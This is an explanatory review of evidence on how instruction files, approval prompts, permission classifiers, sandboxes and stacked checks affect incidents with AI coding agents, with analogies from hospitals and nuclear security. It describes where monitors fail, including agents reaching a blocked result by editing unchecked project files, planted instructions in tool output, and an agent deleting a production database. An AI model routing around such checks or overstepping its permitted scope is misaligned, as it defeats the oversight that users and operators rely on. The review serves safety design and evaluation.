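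| Rules in the file | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 12.7 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 23.8 |
| 800 | 3.2 | 15.9 |
| 3,200 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Both models did best with 200 rules. With all 3,200, Sonnet followed only slightly more of the relevant rules than it had with a file of ten, and Haiku followed fewer. This result is stronger evidence against very long lists than the benchmark, because the conclusion doesn't depend on some rules mattering more than others. But the largest file is roughly 120,000 tokens, the length of a long book, so the result is weak evidence about a file of a few pages. The best number of rules is also uncertain, because the files contained different rules and some were easier than others. In a smaller pool of 800 rules, Sonnet did best with 400.

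After Liu and colleagues subtracted a penalty for tokens, the best files they tested had 5 to 10 rules for Haiku and 20 to 40 for Sonnet. These small numbers depend on the penalty they chose, which for loading a typical rule is a tenth of the value of following one. With half that penalty, Sonnet's best file in the smallest pool contained all 200 rules.

### Instruction files of ordinary length

A study closer to everyday use, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), found different results. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied the size of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines. One rule told the agent to begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with a particular comment. Agents never added this comment unprompted, so a program could easily measure compliance.

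McMillan found no detectable effect of file size. The data were 10 to 20 times more likely if size made no difference than under the alternative tested. The study had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point change in compliance, but only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point change due to size, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Liu and colleagues report that *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, another 2026 study of real configuration files, also found no drop within a small range of sizes.

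A contradictory instruction made no detectable difference either. In some sessions, a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, and the agent followed the original rule about as often as before. This seems to be evidence against the idea that conflict between rules reduces compliance. But the agent could simply obey the original rule and ignore the other, whereas in Kutomanov's example about lines of code, the model had to satisfy all six rules in the same piece of work.

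McMillan's study measured compliance with one easy rule surrounded by other material, so it doesn't show whether an agent can follow a hundred demanding rules. Liu and colleagues enlarged a file from 40 rules to 200, sizes that a real project might reach, and Sonnet 5.5's compliance with the same relevant rules fell from 55% to 31%. About 50 of the 200 rules applied to any one task. The number of rules that apply at the same time may therefore matter more than the length of the file. That would reconcile the two results, but neither study varied file length and the number of applicable rules separately.

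Other factors had larger effects in McMillan's sessions. Compliance differed by 26 points between two of the coding tasks. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote, though not steadily. In sessions where the agent omitted the comment, the first omission typically came at about the fourth function. McMillan noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, an agent could become less likely to follow even a very short list of rules as a long task goes on.

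An instruction file may not help even when an agent follows it, because following an unsuitable rule leads to worse results than ignoring it. McMillan describes an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) in which instruction files tended to lower coding agents' success rate while raising the cost of running them by over 20%.

### One sentence or a long procedure

Johnson and Naimi's healthcare benchmark tests governance text more realistically, because the agents had to complete cases with software tools instead of fitting words into an essay. They tested a full governance procedure, a condensed version and a one-sentence instruction on Alibaba's Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters. The one-sentence instruction told the agent to reread every change it made and confirm that the system had saved it.

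| Text added to the task | Fully successful runs | Average score, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 20 | 0.43 |
| One sentence about checking changes | 4 of 20 | 0.59 |
| Condensed procedure, about 1,200 characters | 2 of 20 | 0.48 |
| Full procedure, about 5,200 characters | 1 of 20 | 0.39 |

Johnson and Naimi conclude that the full procedure did badly because of its length, since the condensed version recovered most of the loss. Length may be the cause, but the two versions differ by one successful run, and shortening the procedure also changed its content. The advantage of the single sentence was also far from statistically significant (p ≈ 0.75). The sentence may have worked because it addressed the most common failure, in which an agent moved on without checking a change it had made. On another open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the full procedure hardly affected the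 average score over 73 tasks (0.330 without it and 0.333 with it).

The full procedure seemed more useful on stronger models, at least for prior authorisation, in which a healthcare provider asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. With Claude Opus 4.8, successes rose from 6 to 10 out of 25 cases. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7-code, they rose from 3 to 8.

The gains did not carry over reliably to other work. In utilisation management, where an insurer decides whether care is necessary, Opus 4.8 improved from 2 to 4 cases out of 25, but Gemini's average score fell by 0.25. Kimi's score fell by 0.19 in care management. GPT-5.6 Sol's score barely changed in any of the three areas.

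Johnson and Naimi explain the results by arguing that a long procedure helps only when a model has spare capacity for the task. This fits the contrast between weak and strong models, but a model's size can't explain why Gemini gained on one kind of work and lost on another. How well the instructions match the case also seems to matter. When Johnson and Naimi replaced the general procedure with a description of what a finished case required, based on that case's own policy and published standards, Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 40% to 68% in prior authorisation but fell from 56% to 40% in care management.

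All these figures come from small samples, with most tasks run once. For prior authorisation with Opus 4.8, the 95% confidence intervals are 12% to 43% without the procedure and 23% to 59% with it, so they overlap widely.

Task success is also an imperfect measure of incidents. An agent that stops to ask a person about a doubtful case may fail the benchmark but avoid harm. An agent may also complete a case by doing something it had no authority to do. A long procedure could therefore reduce both successful runs and incidents, but these scores would show only the drop in successful runs.

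## Do automated checks escape the limits of human review?

Automated checks don't get tired, and they can stop an action even when the model hasn't followed any of the written rules. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands, no matter how many prompts had come before. But a check can only evaluate the actions that reach it, several checks can miss the same action, and a check that blocks too much sends work back to people.

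### How a permission classifier handles an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier takes over most of the decisions that users would otherwise make at approval prompts. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run at once. So do actions that match the user's own allow rules, but auto mode suspends rules that are broad enough to let any program run.
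2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because people can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, goes to the classifier's fast filter and, if that objects, to its slower review.
4. If the slower review also objects, the software blocks the action and tells the agent to find a safer route instead of a way around the block.
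5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approvals, or ends the session if no user is present.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway its decision. It also withholds the results of the agent's tools, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* objects that an attack on one language model may also work on a second model guarding it. Withholding this text only partly answers the objection, because an attacker who controls the agent can still influence the wording of the command the classifier checks.

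A classifier does not tire, but it can repeatedly misjudge what a user has agreed to. In Anthropic's engineering post of March 2026, the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% but missed 17% of real dangerous actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked it to overwrite the project's shared history.

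*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. Among the other 160, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Across all 253, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions.

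Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. But when the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a project file. The classifier did not check those edits, so making it more accurate wouldn't solve this problem.

Developers can improve an automated check by giving it better information, without adding another check. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

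### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, meant a severity score of 7 or more out of 10. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

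Users chose the mode themselves, so the comparison was not randomised. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would have kept their riskiest work under manual approval, which could produce more serious harm there even if the two modes were equally safe. The opposite bias is also possible if auto mode sessions ran for longer, because each one would have given the agent more chances to do harm.

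Grading only flagged sessions creates another problem, which these invented figures illustrate:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode has a lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions but more serious harm overall. This reversal happens whenever the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as other sessions. They could do so if they also flag dangerous attempts that the classifier blocked, which would add sessions without harm to the flagged auto mode group. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session.

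Using a model as the grader could also favour auto mode. The classifier typically errs by treating a vague request as consent, and the grader had to judge whether the user had asked for the action. If the grader made the same mistake, it would accept actions that the classifier had wrongly allowed.

Even if the gap is real, the classifier's judgement may not explain all of it. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest allow rules, and closing that bypass could explain part of the gap.

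The result points in the same direction as the experiment on testers, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands. The classifier probably does better than a typical user clicking through prompts, but how much this reduces harm is unknown.

### False alarms add up, and misses overlap

A dangerous action gets through a series of checks only if every check misses it, but one false alarm is enough to stop a harmless action. Ten independent checks that each stop 1% of harmless actions together stop 9.6% of them.

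More checks should at least mean far fewer misses. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions together let through only 0.1%. But suppose a tenth of each check's misses are common to all of them, perhaps because none of them recognises a certain kind of command. Then 1% of dangerous actions defeat every check, and with $n$ checks

$$\text{share of dangerous actions let through} = 0.01 + 0.99 \times \left(\frac{0.09}{0.99}\right)^n$$

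For three checks this is about 1.1%, or eleven times the share under independence.

| Checks | Danger let through if independent | Danger let through with shared misses | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 | Almost none | 1.0% | 9.6% |

With shared misses, going from three checks to ten prevents hardly any more danger but triples the share of harmless actions stopped.

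Automated checks can miss the same actions much more often than they would if their errors were independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran several checks on the same 1,119 example actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of those 560. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When a set of 174 fixed text patterns replaced one of the models, the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors, even though the patterns alone missed 13.4%.

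A check's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the pattern check used alone missed a fifth fewer actions, but it caught nothing that any three of the models together had not already caught.

But fixed patterns missed 52.9% of a set of actions from areas they were not written for. Yang's tests also had no attacker, and someone who knew the patterns could write a command that matched none of them. Some of the overlap between models may reflect actions that are hard for anyone to judge. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the overlap to this difficulty, depending on the method, so the rest can't safely be blamed on a weakness that language models share.

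False alarms can also be more common than the simple calculation implies. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards together around an older open model and found that they refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted by combining their individual rates. Four of the seven had been tuned to block only 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. The test requests included harmless counterparts of harmful ones, so 83% is not typical of everyday use. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of work may not hold on another.

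One way to reduce wrongful refusals is to act only when several checks agree. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots. It estimates that the layers would wrongly refuse 7.8% of legitimate requests, and treats this rate as unacceptable. In the revised design, an alarm from a single layer raises a risk score but does not cause a refusal by itself.

Requiring checks to agree before they block an action lets more dangerous actions through. If any one of three independent checks with the rates in the table can block an action, they stop 3% of harmless actions and miss 0.1% of dangerous ones. If two have to agree, false alarms fall to 0.03%, but misses rise to 2.8%. Voting also doesn't help against a danger that only one check can detect, and the illustrative model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes such attacks.

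Checks can disable each other. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that wrapped four defences around an agent's memory to protect it from planted information. One of them could no longer reach the memory and failed on every question until the researchers fixed it. They noticed because the software crashed, but a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. Such interference could produce a U-shaped relationship between governance and incidents more directly than overlap between checks, because a new check that disables an old one can let more danger through.

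### Designs that leave nothing to detect

A check has to work every time an agent attempts something dangerous. If agents attempt the same dangerous action 1,000 times a year, a check that misses 1% of attempts lets it happen ten times. A design that makes the action impossible avoids these misses, as long as people build and configure it correctly. For example, an agent that can only choose repairs from a fixed list can't invent a destructive one.

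In *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) studied how one of them, a professor of software engineering, used both approaches. Over 12 weeks, he used Claude to build a system that makes course documents accessible to people with disabilities. He read almost none of the code. Instead, when he noticed a recurring kind of failure, he either added a check to detect it or changed the architecture so that it could not recur.

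The engineer kept notes on 88 events he thought important. The team classed 35 as concerning "controls", meaning only mechanisms that detect or contain failures, and 20 as concerning architecture. In one case, agents audited whether each part of the program stayed within its boundaries, but the audits were expensive and inconsistent, and violations accumulated as the code grew. The engineer then wrote a formal catalogue of the parts and their boundaries, which let ordinary programs replace the auditing agents.

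Detection mechanisms tended to accumulate. The project had 14 complementary mechanisms for failures in the handover of work between agents, more than for any other type of failure. By the end, the tests, checks, documentation and tools came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times as many as the product.

The case shows that an engineer can replace human review of code with a great deal of automation, although this engineer had sixteen years of experience and full authority to change the system. It doesn't show that architecture prevents more failures than checks do, because there was no comparison project and the figures of 35 and 20 are counts of notes that one person chose to write, not of failures prevented.

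A sandbox applies the same principle to an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one that limits which folders an agent can change and which servers it can contact. The operating system enforces both limits, even on programs that the agent's commands start. Without the network limit, an agent could send out any file it can read, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox by changing certain files.

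Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. At that rate, a session with 300 prompts would have about 48 instead. That would keep it below 50 prompts, the point after which Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. However, the 84% figure measures the burden on users, and Anthropic gives no corresponding count of harmful actions.

The web version of Claude Code keeps the user's repository password outside the sandbox, so the agent never has it and can't leak it. A separate program inspects each upload, confirms that it goes to the permitted branch of the project, and only then adds the password.

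A sandbox limits only the tools and connections it covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, its sandbox for shell commands doesn't contain Claude Code's built-in file tools or its connections to outside services. An agent in any sandbox with network access can also leak data it can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company revised its designs after failures at sandbox boundaries and along permitted network routes.

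How an automated check is configured matters just as much. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* traces the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production during a development task.

### When extra automation helps

When people review every request, adding controls stops helping once the extra requests exhaust the reviewers. If an automated check decides most requests, the organisation can control more actions before incidents start to rise, so the level of governance with the fewest incidents is higher.

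OpenAI's figures illustrate how much approval work automation can take over. In a snapshot of internal use, Trębacz and colleagues count 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted users for the other 720. The reviewing agent instead approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. The reviewing agent is imperfect, catching 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached, but it left users with very few prompts to tire them.

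This benefit depends on the check making the decision. If it identified 83% of dangerous actions but passed them to a person who refused only 17% of those, together they would stop about 14%. One of the models in Yang's study flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. If people approved these as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 41 would run. Counting actions flagged for review as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions.

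Even a check that blocks actions itself can return work to people if it has too many false alarms. Under Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks in a session, the number of harmless actions needed to trigger the return to manual approval would be roughly as follows:

| System | False-alarm rate | Harmless checked actions before twenty blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two-stage classifier | 0.4% | 5,000 |
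| Ten independent checks at 1% each | 9.6% | 210 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 8.5% | 235 |

An agent could reach 210 checked actions in a single long task. It could hit the limit of three blocks in a row sooner, because agents often retry something similar after a false alarm. The user then has to approve commands partway through a task they may not have been following. Anthropic's experiment didn't test people in that position, but there is little reason to expect them to do better than the testers.

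The curve flattens if a new check mostly catches what an old one already catches. It turns upwards if the new check's false alarms also lead people to bypass the whole system. The next table adds a second check to a model that misses 10.5% of dangerous actions. The last column gives the share of work that would have to move outside all checks to cancel the second check's benefit, assuming this work is as risky as the rest and nothing else stops the dangerous actions.

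| Second check | Danger missed by both | Bypass that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns (Yang's result) | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| Another model (Yang's result) | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| One that catches nothing new | 10.5% | Any |

A second model would therefore do more harm than good if it drove an extra 6% of work outside the checks. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users choose the unguarded Full Access mode because manual approvals frustrate them, but they don't measure how many would do so because of automated false alarms. When OpenAI deployed an agent that reviews code, it accepted a slightly lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms because it expected people to bypass a slow or noisy tool.

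## What do medicine, industrial safety and software delivery show about heavy procedures?

Hospitals, nuclear sites and construction firms have used layered procedures for much longer than AI developers have. Their experience is good evidence that extra checks eventually stop helping, but much weaker evidence that adding them does harm. Most of the field studies measure attention or recorded errors, and the clearest rises in harm under heavy control come from modelling studies.

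### Reminders on a doctor's screen

Medical software interrupts doctors much as a coding agent interrupts its user. When a prescribed drug could interact badly with another, the software shows an alert, and the doctor either changes the prescription or overrides the alert. Overriding the alert lets the prescription go ahead, just as approving a prompt lets a command run.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

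With each additional reminder per patient visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. The table shows how many reminders a clinician would accept at this rate, compared with one who gets a single reminder per visit.

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each one | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.47 |
| 4 | 34% | 1.37 |
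| 5 | 24% | 1.20 |
| 6 | 17% | 1.01 |

On these figures, clinicians act on the most reminders when they get three, and those who get six act on no more than those who get one. The median in the study was 3.2. But the peak is uncertain, and the ends of the 95% confidence interval put it at two reminders or at five. The calculation also assumes that differences between clinicians show what would happen if one clinician got more reminders.

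Other results from the study don't fit a simple explanation based on fatigue. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Those who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, possibly because their patients were taking more drugs. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination had acceptance that peaked early and then fell. Ancker and colleagues suspect that many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

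Repetition seems to have mattered more than time. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. When this share was five percentage points higher, acceptance was 10% lower. Clinicians overrode repeats 88% of the time if they had overridden the first reminder, and 52% of the time if they had accepted it. Much of this could be good judgement, since a doctor with a sound reason to decline a test in March may have the same reason in June.

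Ancker and colleagues suggest cutting repeated reminders. Coding agents already offer a similar option, which lets users choose not to be asked again about a command. But repetition is a less reliable sign that nothing has changed for commands than for medical reminders. If the agent rewrites a script between runs, one that was harmless in the morning may delete files in the afternoon. Removing repeated requests would be safer if the software asked again whenever the script's contents had changed.

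None of these figures is an error rate, because clinicians have good reasons for many of their overrides and Ancker and colleagues did not examine which ones were mistakes. They cite a smaller study in which experts reviewed overridden alerts about drug interactions. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. Of the medical evidence on alerts, this study comes closest to showing that more alerts lead to worse decisions, but it did not measure injuries to patients.

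Changes in override rates are also easy to misread. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%, without paying any more attention than before.

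Some hospital staff went further and ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them because false ones had worn them out, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on devices that track patients continuously. Of the 48 studies in the review that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 mainly positive ones. Bypassing alerts could turn a plateau in harm into a rise, but these study counts mostly reflect workload and interruptions.

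### A second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them, similar to a rule that two people must approve an agent's action. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines given with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is a 29% reduction, or about one fewer error for every 1,160 medicines. The study's researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

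The fall from 2.98 to 2.12 errors per 1,000 doesn't show what share of errors the second nurse caught. If the first nurse was as careful as before, the second caught 29% of the remaining errors. But the rate would also be 2.12 if the first nurse, expecting a colleague to look, let through 5.3 errors per 1,000 and the second caught 60% of them. If the hospital could restore the first nurse's sense of responsibility, errors would fall only in the second case.

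Koyama and colleagues systematically reviewed the research on double-checking. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, the review found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites them for the stronger claim that double-checking is not effective. Insufficient evidence does not rule out a benefit, a plateau or even harm.

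One reason for the uncertainty is that few of the comparative studies established whether nurses had checked independently. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse only confirms the first nurse's answer. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* points out that hospital records can show a completed check in either case. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons staff don't follow the procedure.

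Approval prompts for AI agents are often primed checks, since the reviewer reads the agent's own description of what a command will do. A second approver who reads the same description is likely to make the same mistake as the first. The nursing evidence counts against a two-person rule for agents only if both approvers rely on that description. It is much less relevant to a rule under which the second reviewer inspects the files or data separately.

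*Medical error in neonatal units* reports a survey of 89 Italian neonatal units that found almost an inverted U. The table leaves out one unit where a pharmacist did the second check. High-alert drugs are those that can do especially serious harm if someone makes a mistake with them.

| What a second nurse checked during preparation | Units | Units reporting five or more errors a year |
|---|---|---|
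| Nothing | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| High-alert drugs only | 34 | 24 (71%) |
| All drugs | 30 | 8 (27%) |

The units with the intermediate policy of targeted checks were the most likely to report frequent errors. This is weak evidence against moderate control, because units may have introduced targeted checks after a run of errors, and the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between units. The difference between units that checked nothing and units that checked everything could easily be due to chance.

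The survey's results also depend on what the units report. *Readiness to report medical treatment errors* (Naveh, Katz-Navon and Stern, 2006), a questionnaire study of internal medicine, surgery and intensive care departments, found that the safety climate may affect how departments use reporting systems. A department that takes errors seriously could therefore have a worse record than one that hides them.

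Procedures are only part of that climate. In *Safety climate in health care organizations*, Katz-Navon, Naveh and Stern (2005) examined them together with the flow of safety information, how staff perceive managers' safety practices, and the priority given to safety. If these elements influence one another, two organisations with identical procedures could have quite different error rates. So could two companies that give their agents the same approval rules, if managers at one of them praise reviewers for speed.

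### How more guards could mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. Engineers use redundancy, meaning duplicate components, so that a system keeps working when one component fails. Sagan argued that redundancy among people can reduce safety in three ways:

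- **Common-mode error:** an added component brings in a fault that can disable the whole system, such as a guard who secretly works for the attackers.
- **Social shirking:** each person does less because others are there to do the job.
- **Overcompensation:** people feel safer and so take greater risks.

The first mechanism can produce a U shape even if nobody gets tired or careless. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains Sagan's example of an aircraft with several engines. An extra engine helps if another one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. To use invented rates, suppose each engine independently stops on 1% of flights and catches fire on 0.01%, and the plane can fly on a single engine.

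| Engines | Losses per 10,000 flights because all engines stop | Losses because an engine catches fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 3 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 4 | 4 |

Two engines are far safer than one, but four are less safe than two. Adding components can reduce safety in this way only if each added component can cause harm by itself. A monitoring program with its own password to the production database can do so, because an attacker who takes over the program gains the password, whereas a person who can only refuse an agent's commands can't. Sagan's first mechanism therefore applies to controls that need powerful access, which gives an organisation a reason to count those controls.

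The case for social shirking depends much more on the numbers assumed. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's example, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn then assumes instead that each addition reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level.

If guards succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, a force of $n$ guards who are each effective with probability $e_n$ succeeds with probability

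$$1-(1-e_n)^n$$

Applying this formula to the three assumptions gives the following results.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per addition | Each loses 15% per addition | Each loses 5% per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | Over 99% |

The first assumption makes six guards useless, the second produces a slow decline after about five, and the third produces a plateau. Bunn considers the second more plausible than the first because many facilities employ large guard forces, which suggests that experienced managers don't see effectiveness collapse. That is not a strong argument, since Sagan warned that managers are tempted to add guards. But Bunn is right that no public data showed how strong the shirking effect is, so the shape of the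 curve was unknown.

The same formula shows how much two approvers would have to relax before they did worse than one. If a single reviewer has a catch rate of $c$, the pair catches less when each member's rate falls below

$$1-\sqrt{1-c}$$

If one reviewer alone catches 75% of dangerous actions, adding a second reduces the share caught only if each reviewer's catch rate then falls below 50%. If one reviewer alone catches 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, each rate would have to fall below about 9%, a drop of nearly half. These thresholds are higher if the two reviewers tend to miss the same actions, because the pair then catches less than it would if their misses were independent.

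Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms, with managers who keep hiring guards until security reaches a target. When infiltration is possible, security rises at first but falls before reaching the target, because the guard force outgrows the organisation's ability to supervise it. Ghaffarzadegan holds that ability constant, which makes a reversal much more likely. Social shirking wastes effort and makes infiltration more damaging. Overcompensation doesn't cause a reversal, but it leaves the site more vulnerable to a common-mode error.

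This suggests that the danger may be growth without matching supervision. An organisation that adds ten reviewing agents but still has one engineer to maintain them would resemble the simulated site. If it also hired more engineers, the simulation would be less cause for concern.

Bunn also describes how adding guards could make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force also makes it possible to require two people for critical tasks, and a single traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five. Reviewers of AI actions could benefit similarly if a larger team let them take breaks or specialise.

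*Redundancy and nuclear security* (Apostolakis, 2004) challenges the analogy with engineering, arguing that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. As Ghaffarzadegan explains it, an extra guard is not necessarily a duplicate, because one guard may be unable to do the whole job. This objection is weaker for AI approvals. A single reviewer can stop a command by refusing it, so a second reviewer is much closer to a duplicate than a second guard is.

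Bunn proposed measuring the effect in the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already used to test their defences. Organisations that already plant known errors among approval requests could measure it far more cheaply by randomly assigning one, two or three reviewers to each planted error. They would have to hide the test from the reviewers, because people who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

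### Procedures that outlive their purpose

In industrial safety, a 2018 paper by Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures and other safety work that accumulate without making operations safer. *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast episode by the paper's authors, lists several sources, including duplicated tasks, tasks applied too generally and tasks that serve as symbols.

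Clutter in this sense would produce only a plateau, unless it takes time or attention away from a control that works. This is plausible on a busy construction site, where the supervisor who completes the paperwork may also inspect the scaffolding. It is less plausible for an automated check that runs in a fraction of a second and never blocks anything.

The definition of clutter can also make the argument circular. If clutter is whatever doesn't improve safety, then by definition more of it doesn't improve safety. To test whether removing clutter helps, researchers first need a way to identify it without looking at the accident record.

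Research on construction firms helps explain how clutter builds up. The Australian Institute of Health & Safety's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that firms found new requirements easy to add, particularly after an incident, but hard to remove. Firms often responded to a serious event with a broad requirement that also covered work without the relevant risk. One safety coordinator described a generic policy that was still in place although it no longer matched what people did. These accounts describe how firms work and do not measure injuries.

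Blanket requirements can multiply quickly. Suppose an organisation uses agents for 20 equally common kinds of task, and after an incident in one kind, it requires a new approval for all 20. After five such incidents, each in a different kind of task, every task needs five approvals. Only one in 20 of those approvals addresses a risk the task actually has, and the rest add to approval fatigue.

Coding agents' instruction files also tend to grow, but they should be easier to prune than a construction firm's procedures. Even so, someone who deletes a safety rule may be blamed for the next incident, while nobody is blamed for keeping a useless one.

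As another example of clutter, AIHS describes some firms that treated their total rate of recordable injuries as a reliable sign of the risk of serious ones, though the evidence did not support this. An organisation could make a similar mistake by adding rules that reduce an agent's minor errors and assuming they also reduce the risk that it deletes a database.

### Amazon's senior sign-off

The case closest to AI agents comes from software delivery. In March 2026, Amazon made a normally optional engineering meeting mandatory after a series of outages. Rogelberg (2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that AI coding features contributed to some of them. Earlier that month, a faulty software change had taken Amazon's shop offline for nearly six hours. According to a briefing note, a "trend of incidents" was partly due to new uses of generative AI for which good safeguards did not yet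 exist.

Amazon responded by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval before making AI-assisted changes, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Techzine also describes an earlier 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, which followed changes that engineers had allowed the company's AI tool Kiro to make. Amazon described the December incidents as extremely limited. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that one affected a single service in parts of mainland China.

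A fall in outages after March would not by itself show that the rule worked. Companies tend to introduce rules after unusually bad periods, and more normal periods usually follow anyway. If a company averages two serious outages a month and adds a rule after a month with six, it should expect about two the next month even if the rule does nothing. Amazon announced other short-term measures at the same time. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November the company had revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use.

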